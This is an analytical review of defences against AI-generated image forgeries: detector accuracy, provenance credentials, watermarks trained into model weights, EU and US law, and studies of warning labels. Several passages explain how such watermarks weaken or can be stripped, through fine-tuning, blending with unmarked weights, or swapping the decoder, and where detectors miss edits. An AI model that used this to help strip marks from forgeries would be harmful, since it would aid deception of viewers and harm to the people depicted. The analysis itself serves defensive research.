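Local edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 edited pictures paired with the original photographs. In 17 of the pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles to suggest that somebody had cleared a fire hazard, and no detector correctly distinguished it from the original. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but Cui and colleagues also found that a commercial detector did worst on sexual forgeries that were mostly genuine photographs. A local edit may leave most of the original pixels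 unchanged, so a detector has little to find.

Yu and colleagues could include only forgeries that somebody had already exposed. These were probably more convincing than the average synthetic picture, since fact-checkers have less reason to investigate an obvious fake. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how detectors perform on deceptive pictures than on most synthetic material online.

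### Does accuracy fall with newer generators?

The detectors that Ren and colleagues tested averaged about 79% accuracy on generators from 2020 and 2021 and about 38% on those from 2024. Wang and colleagues measured how many pictures several leading detectors caught from each of eight generators, ordered by release date from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Nano Banana Pro. Those detectors were nearly perfect on GenImage, a standard collection from 2023, but fell to around chance or far below it on the most advanced commercial generators, with a low of 0.12% on Nano Banana Pro.

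A detector's average accuracy can also hide wide variation between generators. *PatchHead* (Qi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector Rajan and colleagues trained on autoencoder copies of photographs averaged 67% balanced accuracy over 17 generators. It scored above 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but only 51% on ProGAN, which is several years older.

Newer pictures are not necessarily harder to recognise. Many of the detectors in these comparisons learned from ProGAN or early Stable Diffusion pictures, so newer generators also tend to be less like the ones in their training data. After Ding and colleagues trained their detector on 26 recent generators, it did almost perfectly on GPT-Image-1.5, from 2025, and GLM-Image, from 2026. The hardest two were SANA-1.5, from 2025, and ERNIE-Image, from 2026, so release date did not predict difficulty. Ren and colleagues also found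 that a few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent generators while others failed almost completely. The decline on newer generators seems to come mostly from detectors going out of date, which their makers can address.

Detectors have a clear advantage over perturbations, which cannot be updated once the photograph is public. But updating a detector can also make it flag more real photographs by mistake. Retraining LTD raised the share of synthetic pictures it caught from 4% to 98%, and the share of photographs it wrongly flagged from 4% to 24%.

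### Claims of success without retraining

Some researchers report detectors that recognise images from unfamiliar generators without being updated. Qi and colleagues trained one on photographs and matching synthetic versions made with Stable Diffusion 2. Most detectors built on a large vision model use its single summary of the whole picture, but theirs combines the model's features for neighbouring regions, because traces of generation may be faint and scattered. Their detector averaged 94.6% balanced accuracy over nine collections, with 89.4% on the worst.

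Guo and colleagues claim stronger results for a detector trained only on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It compares a picture with learned typical examples, or prototypes, of real and synthetic pictures with similar content. They report that it was 95% to 98% accurate on four collections from social networks and creative sites, while most of its rivals scored between 46% and 75%. Its average accuracy was 97% over seven collections, which included pictures from recent commercial generators.

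A fair test of this claim would need generators released after training. Most of the test pictures came from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. But Guo and colleagues' detector relies on Perception Encoder, a large vision model that other researchers had already trained on pictures from the web. Those pictures may have included output from some of the test generators, in which case the encoder could have learned useful differences between real and synthetic pictures before Guo and colleagues began. Testing the detector on generators released after the encoder would remove this doubt.

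The test would also need lightly edited photographs, which Yu and colleagues' results suggest could be a weak point. Their PE-518 detector, which uses a smaller version of the prototype detector's encoder, scored between 91% and 99% on four collections from social networks and creative sites but caught only 23% of the circulating forgeries. The prototype might do better, because Guo and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed while Yu and colleagues adjusted them. DDA, the strongest rival in Qi and colleagues' comparison, averaged 91.6% on their nine collections but caught only 38% of Yu and colleagues' forgeries.

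Finally, the test pictures should have gone through a platform's compression. Guo and colleagues partly meet this condition, because two of their collections come from social networks. Compression also has to be the same for real and synthetic pictures. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes that GenImage is biased in this respect and corrects for it by lightly compressing all the generated pictures before testing. Other kinds of processing can do more damage than compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors that need no training on synthetic pictures, and the AUC of its strongest pair fell only from 0.83 to 0.77 between the lightest and heaviest compression. Moderate blurring, by contrast, cut the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' detector from about 88% to 60%.

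### What a flag is worth when synthetic pictures are rare

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, but on a social network the real ones may far outnumber the synthetic ones. Suppose people upload a million pictures, 1% of them synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 real ones. Only 15% of its flags are right. In general,

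share of flags that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of pictures that are synthetic, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. With p at 1% and T at 90%, the result depends heavily on F.

| False positive rate | Wrong flags per million pictures | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 99% |

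The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens to flagged pictures. If people review each one, 1% may be acceptable, since about half of the pictures they review will be synthetic. If a platform labels or removes flagged pictures automatically, it needs a rate of 0.1% or lower, and at 0.1% it would still wrongly label or remove 990 of every million uploads.

The detectors in Yu and colleagues' test fall well short of this. At Gemini's error rates, a million uploads would produce about 6,000 correct flags and 15,500 wrong ones, so 28% of flags would be correct. At the average error rates of the ten dedicated detectors, only about 2% would be correct. Everyday snapshots may cause fewer false alarms than news photographs of unusual events, so the real figures could be better.

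A platform can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more synthetic pictures. The NTIRE contest results can be used to estimate roughly how many. If the scores of real and synthetic pictures follow bell curves of equal width, the winner, with an AUC of 0.971 on altered pictures, would catch about 85% of synthetic ones at a false positive rate of 5%, 64% at 1%, and 34% at 0.1%. On unaltered pictures it would catch about 78% at 0.1%. Even one of the best detectors might therefore have to miss two thirds of altered synthetic pictures for its flags to be reliable enough for automatic use.

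Small false positive rates are also hard to verify. If a detector flagged none of Yu and colleagues' 638 photographs, its true rate could still be almost 0.5%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 photographs with no false positives. Photographs taken before image generators existed would be an easy source, since they are certainly genuine, but they may not resemble those from today's phones.

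Flags are much more reliable when there is already a reason for suspicion. If half of the pictures that people report to a platform are synthetic, 95% of the flags from the detector in the first example would be right. Missed forgeries then become the bigger danger. At B-Free's rates, about 40% of the reported pictures that the detector labelled real would be forgeries, so a platform that relied on it would wrongly reject many complaints from people like the woman with the holiday photograph.

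## Can provenance cover models whose users do not cooperate?

A platform that judges a complaint from the pixels alone will often get it wrong. Its task would be easier if the program that made the forgery had marked it, as several large online generators now do. But someone who runs a downloaded model at home controls every step, so they can decline to attach a Content Credential and skip any marking done by separate software around the model. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, note that skipping it can be as simple as removing one line of code. Some developers therefore want to build the mark into the model itself, while other supporters of provenance would mark genuine pictures instead.

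### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic. Online services made and marked 80 of them, and people with downloaded models made the other 20 to deceive viewers. A tool that looks for generators' marks finds the 80. About 2% of the other 920 pictures are synthetic, compared with 10% at the start, so an unmarked picture is more likely to be genuine. But all 20 deceptive pictures are still there, and viewers may trust them more because they passed a check.

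A missing camera credential could count against forgeries from any model, but only if nearly all genuine pictures have one. Let p be the share of pictures that are forged, and c the share of genuine pictures that reach the viewer with a credential. If no forgery has a trusted credential, an unsigned picture is more likely to be forged than genuine when

p > (1 − p)(1 − c).

If 10% of pictures are forged, c has to be above 89%, and if 1% are forged, above 99%. Young and colleagues expect most checks to find nothing for now, so c is probably much closer to zero.

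### Credentials that platforms drop

Even if every phone signed its pictures, c would still depend on what happens to the files afterwards. Many social networks discard the embedded credentials, though good figures on how often this happens are scarce. A platform can also read a credential to add its own label without including the credential in the files people download.

When platforms strip credentials, a missing credential becomes much weaker evidence of forgery. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pictures contains 900 genuine ones and 100 forgeries without credentials. If phones and cameras sign 90% of the genuine pictures and platforms keep the credential on 40% of those, 576 genuine pictures arrive without one. A picture without a credential then has a 15% chance of being a forgery, compared with 53% if platforms had kept every credential. Pictures also tend to pass through more than one service.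 If each service kept credentials half the time, only one in eight credentials would survive three services.

EU law puts little pressure on platforms to change this. Under the European Commission's July guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules (2026), a platform that only passes on other people's pictures has no duty under those rules, though the Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve marks. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies the rules, also only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to keep the metadata.

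A pixel watermark survives this treatment better than an embedded record, and it is the only kind of mark a developer can build into the model.

### Training a watermark into the weights

A developer trains a weight-embedded watermark into a model's parameters, so that the model's ordinary output carries it. DistSeal, a method for images by Rebuffi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, works in two stages.

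They begin by training a pair of networks. An embedder, W, makes a small change to a picture's latent z that encodes a message m of 64 bits:

z′ = z + s·W(z, m),

where s sets the strength of the watermark. The model's decoder turns z′ into a picture. The training program then alters the picture as users might, by cropping, rotating, compressing or darkening it, and a second network, the extractor, tries to read the 64 bits. Training continues until the extractor usually succeeds and a third network struggles to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

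At this point the watermark is still a separate step that a user could skip. In the second stage, the researchers build it into one of the model's own parts:

- **The denoiser.** They continue its training on marked latents, always with the same message, until it produces such latents by itself.
- **The decoder.** They train it to turn an ordinary latent z into the picture that the original decoder would have made from z′.

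The developer then publishes only the retrained model. This model has no separate marking step to remove, and generating a picture takes no extra time. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same 64 bits, so the watermark can identify the model but not the person who used it.

Rebuffi and colleagues measured the share of watermark bits that the extractor read correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For a diffusion model that generates pictures of a given category, the average over many alterations to the pictures was 94.8% with the watermark in the denoiser and 96.8% with it in the decoder. Combining compression, cropping and darkening lowered these to 83.4% and 91.3%. The watermark barely changed picture quality. FID, which measures the distance between the model's output and real photographs, was 10.7 without a watermark, 10.9 with one in the denoiser and 11.5 with one in the decoder.

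Changing the latent mattered. When Rebuffi and colleagues tried to train an ordinary pixel watermark into the same decoder, the extractor's accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing. Training the watermark in more strongly raised accuracy to 93% but worsened the FID to 17.1. They think pixel watermarks consist of patterns too fine for the decoder to learn.

These models generate pictures from scratch, whereas the stranger with the holiday photograph uses an editor. A watermark in the decoder should still appear in his edited picture, because a latent editor passes the whole picture through the decoder, including the parts he didn't ask to change. Some editing software may paste the original pixels back into those parts, and the watermark would then cover only the altered area.

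### What fine-tuning does to the watermark

People who download a model often adapt it, which can gradually remove the watermark even if nobody intends that. The training pictures are usually ordinary photographs without the watermark, so each training step moves the model back towards unmarked output.

Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by training LoRAs on 50 unmarked pictures of a single category, both for the diffusion model and for an autoregressive one, which builds a picture piece by piece. Both models had the watermark in the part that a LoRA changes. The table gives the share of bits the extractor could still read and a rough estimate of how often a checker would detect the watermark. The estimate assumes that reading errors fall at random and that the checker flags any picture in which at least 45 of the 64 bits match, which would happen by chance for about one in 1,300 unmarked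 pictures.

| Model and training | Bits read correctly | Pictures a checker would flag (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, gentle training | 82% | 99% |
| Autoregressive, gentle training | 76% | 90% |
| Diffusion, stronger training | 70% | about half |
| Autoregressive, stronger training | 65% | about a fifth |

Fine-tuning weakens a watermark in the denoiser but doesn't remove it immediately. If errors cluster in particular bits or images, the true detection rates could be quite different.

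A watermark in the decoder avoids this problem, because a LoRA normally leaves the decoder alone. This helps against the most common kind of misuse model, a well-known base model with a private add-on for one person's face. However, a user can replace the decoder with a compatible one that has no watermark. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend watermarking the decoder when people will keep adapting the generator, and the denoiser when an unmarked decoder is already public.

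Researchers working on text models have run broader tests of durability. Their numbers do not carry over to pictures, but the developer's problem is the same. A text watermark makes a model slightly favour a secret set of words that changes with the preceding words. A detector checks whether a passage contains more of those words than chance would produce. An online service can apply this preference as it picks each word. With a downloaded model, the user controls that step, so the preference has to be in the weights.

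Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, present OpenMark, which trains a copy of a language model to imitate a version of the model that has the secret preference. Earlier methods fixed the preference in advance, and the copy learned it imperfectly. OpenMark adjusts the preference during training towards patterns that the copy can learn. It also estimates which change to the weights would erase the watermark fastest, and trains the copy to lose less of the watermark when its weights change in that way.

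The table gives results for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The fine-tuning used a set of mathematics problems.

| Change to the model | Caught at a 5% false positive rate | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% |
| Quantization | 93–98% | 77–91% |
| Fine-tuning, 300 steps | 70% | 43% |
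| Fine-tuning, 1,500 steps | 37% | 17% |
| Equal blend with the unmarked original | 57% | 28% |

At the 5% false-positive rate, the best of the earlier methods in the same test caught 48% after 300 steps and 23% after 1,500, so OpenMark is a clear improvement. But a detection rate of 37% is not much use for screening. If one passage in 100 came from the fine-tuned model, only about 7% of the passages the detector flagged would be from that model.

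Xue and colleagues also looked at why the watermark fades. Detection collapsed when they fine-tuned a marked model on ordinary text, but held up when they used text that already had the watermark. The training material seems to matter more than further training itself. This is a problem for image models, because somebody who trains a LoRA on a woman's holiday photographs is training on unmarked pictures.

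Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, mark a language model's text by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities. This takes less compute than retraining the whole model. Their detector compares how likely a passage is under the marked model and under the original. Quantization barely affected detection, and the method still caught at least 99% of passages at a 1% false positive rate. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model to follow instructions, they could still detect all of its news-style writing, but only 70% of its answers to instructions.

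The watermark therefore weakened most on the kind of text that the fine-tuning had taught the model to write. If image models behave the same way, a LoRA of one person's face could weaken the watermark most on pictures of that person. It would be important to test this before assuming it.

Bakshi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gloaguen and others, which found that no existing text watermark reliably survived the changes people commonly make to open models, although quantization had little effect. Newer methods have slowed the loss of the watermark, but they remain vulnerable to fine-tuning.

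### Models that developers have already released

None of this helps with the copies of Stable Diffusion and SDXL already on users' disks, which developers cannot change. Many of the forgeries that Cui and colleagues collected came from these models. A developer could publish a marked version of an old model, but people misusing the original would have no reason to switch.

Old releases also make it harder to protect new ones. OpenStamp's detector depends on the developer keeping the original weights private, because anyone with both the original and the watermarked weights could work out the watermark by comparing them. Bakshi and colleagues say the method does not apply to models whose original weights are already public. Blending a marked model with its unmarked original nearly halved OpenMark's detection rate, and this too is possible only if the original is available.

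How durably a developer can watermark an image model depends largely on whether the model reuses an old decoder. If it does, an unmarked copy of that decoder is already public, so the developer has to put the watermark in the denoiser, where fine-tuning gradually removes it. A developer who trains a new decoder can give it a more durable watermark before anyone else has a copy. However, reusing an old autoencoder helps the other two protections, because perturbations aimed at its encoder keep working on new models and reconstruction tests can recognise their output.

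Coverage could grow fairly quickly if the developers of popular base models built watermarks into their new releases. In under five months, Flux became a leading tool for depicting real people, so a watermarked successor might account for a large share of new pictures within a year or two. Misusers who know about the watermark could stay with older models or move to any new one without it. But many people who make these pictures probably ignore watermarks and would use whatever model works best.

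The watermark is also useful only while somebody can detect it. Xue and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the detector private, since a public detector would help people remove the watermark. If the developer shuts down, its images will still carry the watermark, but nobody else may be able to check for it. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory that stops offering its own detection tool without replacing it must give the tool to the authorities.

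### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. A provider is, roughly, whoever puts a system on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The second date is too recent to tell how many older systems comply. Providers don't have to mark pictures generated before the duty applied. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

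The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover these transparency duties, so they still apply under an open licence. However, they apply to AI systems, not models. According to the European Commission, a developer who openly releases a component, such as a model that is not itself a system, has no duty to mark anything. The Commission encourages such developers to build in marking where that is proportionate and feasible.

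| Who | Duty under the transparency rules |
|---|---|
| A company that runs an image generator online | Must mark its output |
| A developer who releases a complete image generator under an open licence | Must make it mark its output |
| A developer who openly releases only the weights | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
| A company that builds a product on those weights | Must mark the product's output |
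| A private person who posts a deepfake for non-professional reasons | None |
| A platform that only hosts the picture | None, though the Commission encourages it to keep marks |

The Commission gives the example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes on it. The provider of the system has to mark the pictures, but the sender doesn't have to label them. Under the guidelines, the labelling duty also doesn't cover private individuals who spread deepfakes on social media. Other laws still apply to them, including the criminal laws on forged intimate pictures.

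The stranger who edits a photograph at home may therefore fall outside every row of the table. The model's developer may have released only weights, the stranger has no labelling duty himself, and the board where he posts the result need not look for a mark. It is less clear whether the software that runs the model on his computer must mark its output. Whoever released it has to make it do so if it counts as a complete generative system, but not if it counts as a component. Authorities may have to settle this case by case, and even a compliant program would not help if he could switch the marking off.

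Open-source groups had worried about the opposite problem, that volunteers could not meet a marking requirement. In *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, Maris wrote for the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, that his only real concern was whether open-source models could feasibly implement marking. He thought the existing rule, which applies the requirement only to models placed on the market, should resolve this.

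Companies that build on open weights may do more than the law to spread marked models. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a company can rely on marking that an upstream developer put into the model if it can show that the marking works. A small company that has to comply would save effort by choosing a model that is already watermarked. This gives developers a commercial reason to add a watermark, and people who download the same model for private use get it too.

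### What the Code of Practice asks of open models

The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 50(2). The law firm Paul Weiss reports that about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, and that companies that have not signed can expect closer scrutiny. The Code's drafters concluded that no single marking technique is good enough for most content, so signatories generally have to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

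Both layers are weaker on a home computer. A program that signs pictures on a user's own machine usually has to keep its secret key there, where the user could extract it. The Code of Practice excuses signatories from securing the key where the setting does not allow it, and gives local use as an example. A signed record from such a program is poor evidence, because somebody who extracted the key could sign a false record, such as one that labels a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

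The remaining option is the watermark, which the Code only encourages model developers to build into the weights. Signatories' terms of use must ban the deliberate removal of metadata, but for models and systems under open licences a note in the documentation is enough. The drafters admit that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". Such a note may keep honest users from removing marks by accident but won't stop a forger.

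Signatories also have to offer a free tool that checks for their marks. But a person with a suspicious picture does not know which model made it and may have to try many tools. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of genuine pictures, and their mistakes are independent, about 18% of genuine pictures will set off at least one. With the stricter 45-bit threshold in the earlier example, the figure would be under 2%. Paul Weiss reports that providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that people can check a picture without running each one separately. That will save time, but each detector will still need a very low false positive rate.

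The Code makes forensic detection, which works on unmarked images, optional, so the legal scheme requires no fallback for a picture from a model that does not mark its output. The drafters judged that the technology was not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, which is consistent with the poor performance of downloaded detectors on images from recent generators. Signatories may restrict forensic detection results to verified experts.

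The Code could help the owner of a signed photograph, because it requires signatories whose systems edit pictures to make their best efforts to keep existing metadata marks on uploaded files. If the woman's phone had signed her holiday photograph and the stranger had used a compliant online editor, the edited picture should still have a record of where it came from, as well as a mark showing that AI had changed it. An editor running on his own computer would not have to keep the record or add the mark.

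### Leaving the forger out of it

Many supporters of provenance would accept most of these limits. Ibrahim and the Microsoft researchers mainly want to certify genuine pictures, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a forger marks anything. Certification instead needs cooperation from photographers, camera makers, software companies, publishers and platforms, most of whom stand to gain from being believed.

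The argument is strongest where somebody can insist on a signature. An insurer can tell customers that it will accept only signed photographs of damage. A newspaper can sign every picture it publishes and tell its readers so. For pictures attributed to that newspaper, c is then 100% at the source, however few people sign their pictures elsewhere. A reader who sees an unsigned picture with the newspaper's name on it has good reason to check for the original on the newspaper's own site. Platforms that drop credentials weaken this, because a genuine copy on a social network would then be unsigned, like a doctored one, but the reader can still check the site.

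On an open social network, nobody can set such a rule. Most people post unsigned snapshots for innocent reasons, and a viewer has no publisher to check with. Certification would expose unsigned forgeries there only if roughly 90% to 99% of genuine pictures (the thresholds calculated above) reached viewers with credentials. That would require nearly every phone to sign by default and nearly every platform to preserve the credentials. Until then, signing can prove that a particular picture is genuine but gives viewers little help with unsigned ones.

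## Which harms can each protection stop?

A signature or a detector's result gives people information about a picture, which helps only if the harm depends on what people believe. Perturbation is meant to keep a forgery from being made at all, so if it works, it can also prevent harms that don't depend on belief.

Deception works only if someone believes the picture. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a 2026 paper on synthetic visual evidence, mentions a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023. Sending an insurer a picture of damage that never happened also depends on belief. A forged intimate picture is a violation even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Imitating an artist's style can also harm her without deceiving anyone, because customers may knowingly choose a picture made by software if it costs less than hers.

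### What labels do to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, and some saw it with a warning label. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 would make the average viewer of a labelled post more sceptical than about 60% of those who saw no label.

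The effect on belief depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels had less effect on people's stated willingness to share the post, which fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations in the two experiments across all labels. Labels that mentioned only AI tended to have little effect on willingness to share.

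All the posts in those experiments were false, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true claims and ordinary photographs. Its 1,354 participants, from the EU and the United States, each judged 24 posts. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated picture, and another saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

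Labels helped a little with the posts they were designed for. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true.

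To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes half of the true claims and 32% of the false ones has a d′ of 0.47, which was the average without labels. With labels the average was 0.41, as if that person now believed 34% of the false claims. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it is in the wrong direction for a measure meant to help people judge the news.

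### Do labels make unlabelled fakes look real?

People who see labels on some AI-generated pictures may assume that any unlabelled picture is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each user saw 12 posts, six of which had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. In the groups that saw labels, only three of those six were labelled. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled pictures by 0.057, about a fifth as much.

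On the study's scale from 0 to 1, these effects are a fall of 0.091 for the "AI-generated" label and a rise of 0.019. If platforms label a share f of all fakes, the average change in how authentic fakes seem is

−0.091f + 0.019(1 − f).

This is zero when f is about 17%. If platforms label more than that, viewers should on average trust fakes less than they would without labels. But forgers who want to deceive people can choose models that leave no mark, so viewers can end up trusting the most harmful fakes more even if their average trust in fakes falls.

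Two other studies found different results for the size of this side effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and that labels lowered belief in true posts. *It Works When It Works* found almost no total effect, because labels on some pictures implied that the others were authentic but also made people more suspicious in general. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' data, the increase in trust was clear only for genuine photographs, where it is welcome, though they warn that their sample was too small to be conclusive. The side effect is probably real but small, and it may partly consist of people trusting real photographs more.

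Credentials on genuine pictures might reduce the extra trust that people place in unlabelled pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with news headlines in which a "Verified" label on checked stories removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones, presumably because a missing label no longer suggested that a story had passed a check. But *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns that people may take a credible record of a picture's origin as proof that its content is true. Experiments on credentials are much smaller and fewer than those on labels, so the effect of the "cr" mark on belief is still uncertain.

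Platform labels don't help when a forger sends a picture privately, as in most fraud. The recipient has to run a detector or insist on a cryptographically signed photograph.

### Harm that does not depend on belief

Even a viewer who knows that a picture is fake may think less of the person in it. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfake videos still influenced viewers who had been warned about them. The psychology news site PsyPost describes an experiment in two countries in which participants found fabricated videos of politicians much less believable than genuine articles, but the videos still hurt the politicians' reputations.

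A label helps even less with intimate imagery. The people on the message board asked for a forgery, so they would learn nothing from an "AI-generated" label on the stranger's edit of the holiday photograph. The woman would still know that strangers were passing round a sexual picture with her face. A label could help if the picture reached her employer, who might otherwise think that she had posed for it. But she mainly needs the picture not to exist or, failing that, to be seen by as few people as possible.

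Only perturbation can prevent a model from making a harmful image, and it does so unreliably, since a perturbation computed for one family of models often does little against another. Limiting the spread of a harmful image depends on finding copies and removing them.

### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, whether authentic or synthetic, as soon as it became law on 19 May 2025, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. According to the law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the removal rule covers most websites, apps and online services where users post content, and a violation can cost a company $53,088.

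The duty covers both real and synthetic pictures, so a platform can handle an honest complaint without using a detector to determine whether the picture is synthetic. The moderator only has to establish that the picture is intimate, that it shows the person who complained, and that she did not consent to its publication.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. On the first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to submit them. Before the deadline, its chairman wrote to companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X to remind them of their obligations (Digital Watch, *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*). In September the agency published instructions for people whose pictures were still online after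 48 hours.

The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer tools for undressing people in photographs, objecting that they gave victims no way to request removal. The complaint was about pictures on the companies' sites rather than the tools, so a company could presumably answer it by adding a request form and keep selling the tool. The new EU ban, by contrast, covers offering such systems.

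The bigger weakness is that the 48 hours start only when the woman requests removal, and she can't do that unless she knows about the picture, which may never leave the thread where it first appeared. An anonymous board may also ignore her, or operate from a country where the FTC has little power. The law probably works best on large social networks, where people who know her are more likely to see the picture and the company has money to lose.

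### Recognising a picture that somebody has already reported

Removing a picture achieves little if someone uploads it again. Platforms can look for repeats by hash matching, which compares a short code computed from each new upload with the codes of reported pictures. The FTC has advised companies to use hashing for this purpose, according to the National Law Review. The Act's removal duty mentions only known identical copies, so preventing later uploads seems to be a recommendation rather than a requirement.

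The cryptographic hashes in Content Credentials are unsuitable here, because resizing or compressing a picture changes them completely. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same. In one simple version, a program shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine grey cells, compares each cell with its right-hand neighbour, and writes 1 if the neighbour is brighter and 0 if not. If the first five cells in a row have brightness 40, 60, 55, 90 and 80, the code begins 1010. In a darker, compressed copy the cells might be 31, 49, 44, 71 and 65, and the code still begins 1010.

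The whole picture gives 64 digits. Suppose the platform treats two pictures as the same if at most 10 digits differ. If the digits of unrelated pictures matched only by chance, about one unrelated pair in 100 million would be wrongly treated as the same. A platform that compares a million uploads with a million reported pictures makes a trillion comparisons, which would produce about 10,000 false matches. Large platforms therefore need longer codes or a stricter limit, and people to check the matches.

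Hash matching requires no knowledge of the model. The hash depends only on the finished picture, so a forgery from a model released yesterday is as easy to match as one from Stable Diffusion. In advice republished by Hays Post (2026), the FTC refers victims to StopNCII.org, which computes the hash on their own device and shares only the hash with participating companies, so they don't have to send the picture to anyone.

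A victim needs a copy of the forgery to hash it. A hash of her original photograph would be a poor substitute, because a heavily altered forgery would not match it, and a lightly altered one might match so closely that the platform would also remove the original. Another forgery made from the same photograph may need its own hash. The message board where the first forgery appeared is also unlikely to check uploads against any hash list.

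### An artist whose work is already online

Most working artists have already published far more than the 20 or so works that an imitator needs. Suppose an illustrator has 300 unprotected works online and protects the next 60 with a tool such as Glaze. A program that collects 20 of her works at random will get about three protected ones. Le and colleagues' experiments on faces suggest that protecting a small share of the images does almost nothing, and an imitator who chooses works by hand can avoid the protected ones.

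An artist who protects her new work gains more if her style changes. Someone who wants to copy her current style then has to train on recent work, most of which could be protected after two or three years. She can also replace the old files on her own website with protected versions. This makes unprotected copies harder to find but doesn't affect files people have saved or models they have already trained.

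Partial protection is also worth more to an artist than to the woman with the holiday photograph. One successful forgery is enough to violate someone, but an illustrator's loss adds up over many imitators and lost commissions. If a perturbation deters a third of the imitators, she may keep some work she would otherwise have lost.

The other protections do little to stop imitation. An artist's signature can expose a picture that someone falsely sells under her name, but not one that someone openly sells as an imitation. A detector can help a customer who wants handmade work. Hash matching fails because every imitation is a new picture.

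### One photograph and one unknown model

Suppose the woman is a professional photographer, so the same holiday picture could be used for all three harms. In August her camera signs the picture. She adds a perturbation computed against several popular open-weight editing models, and her editing program signs the new version before she posts it. In October a developer releases a base model with a new encoder and decoder and no watermark, and the stranger downloads it.

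The perturbation may have little effect on the new model. The stranger's output has no credential or watermark, and a detector that wasn't trained on the model's pictures will probably miss most of them. He could use the model to make a fake picture of her being arrested or an intimate picture of her. With more of her photographs, he could also train a LoRA that copies her style.

| Harm | Protection | Who must act, and when | If it fails | Repair later |
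|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake arrest scene | Perturbation | She, before posting | The scene looks convincing | Not for copies people have saved |
| | Signed original | Her camera, when she takes the picture; platforms, by keeping the record; viewers, by checking it | Viewers judge the fake by its looks | She can publish the signed original beside the fake |
| | Detector | The platform, when someone posts the fake | The fake spreads without a label | The platform can update the detector and scan again |
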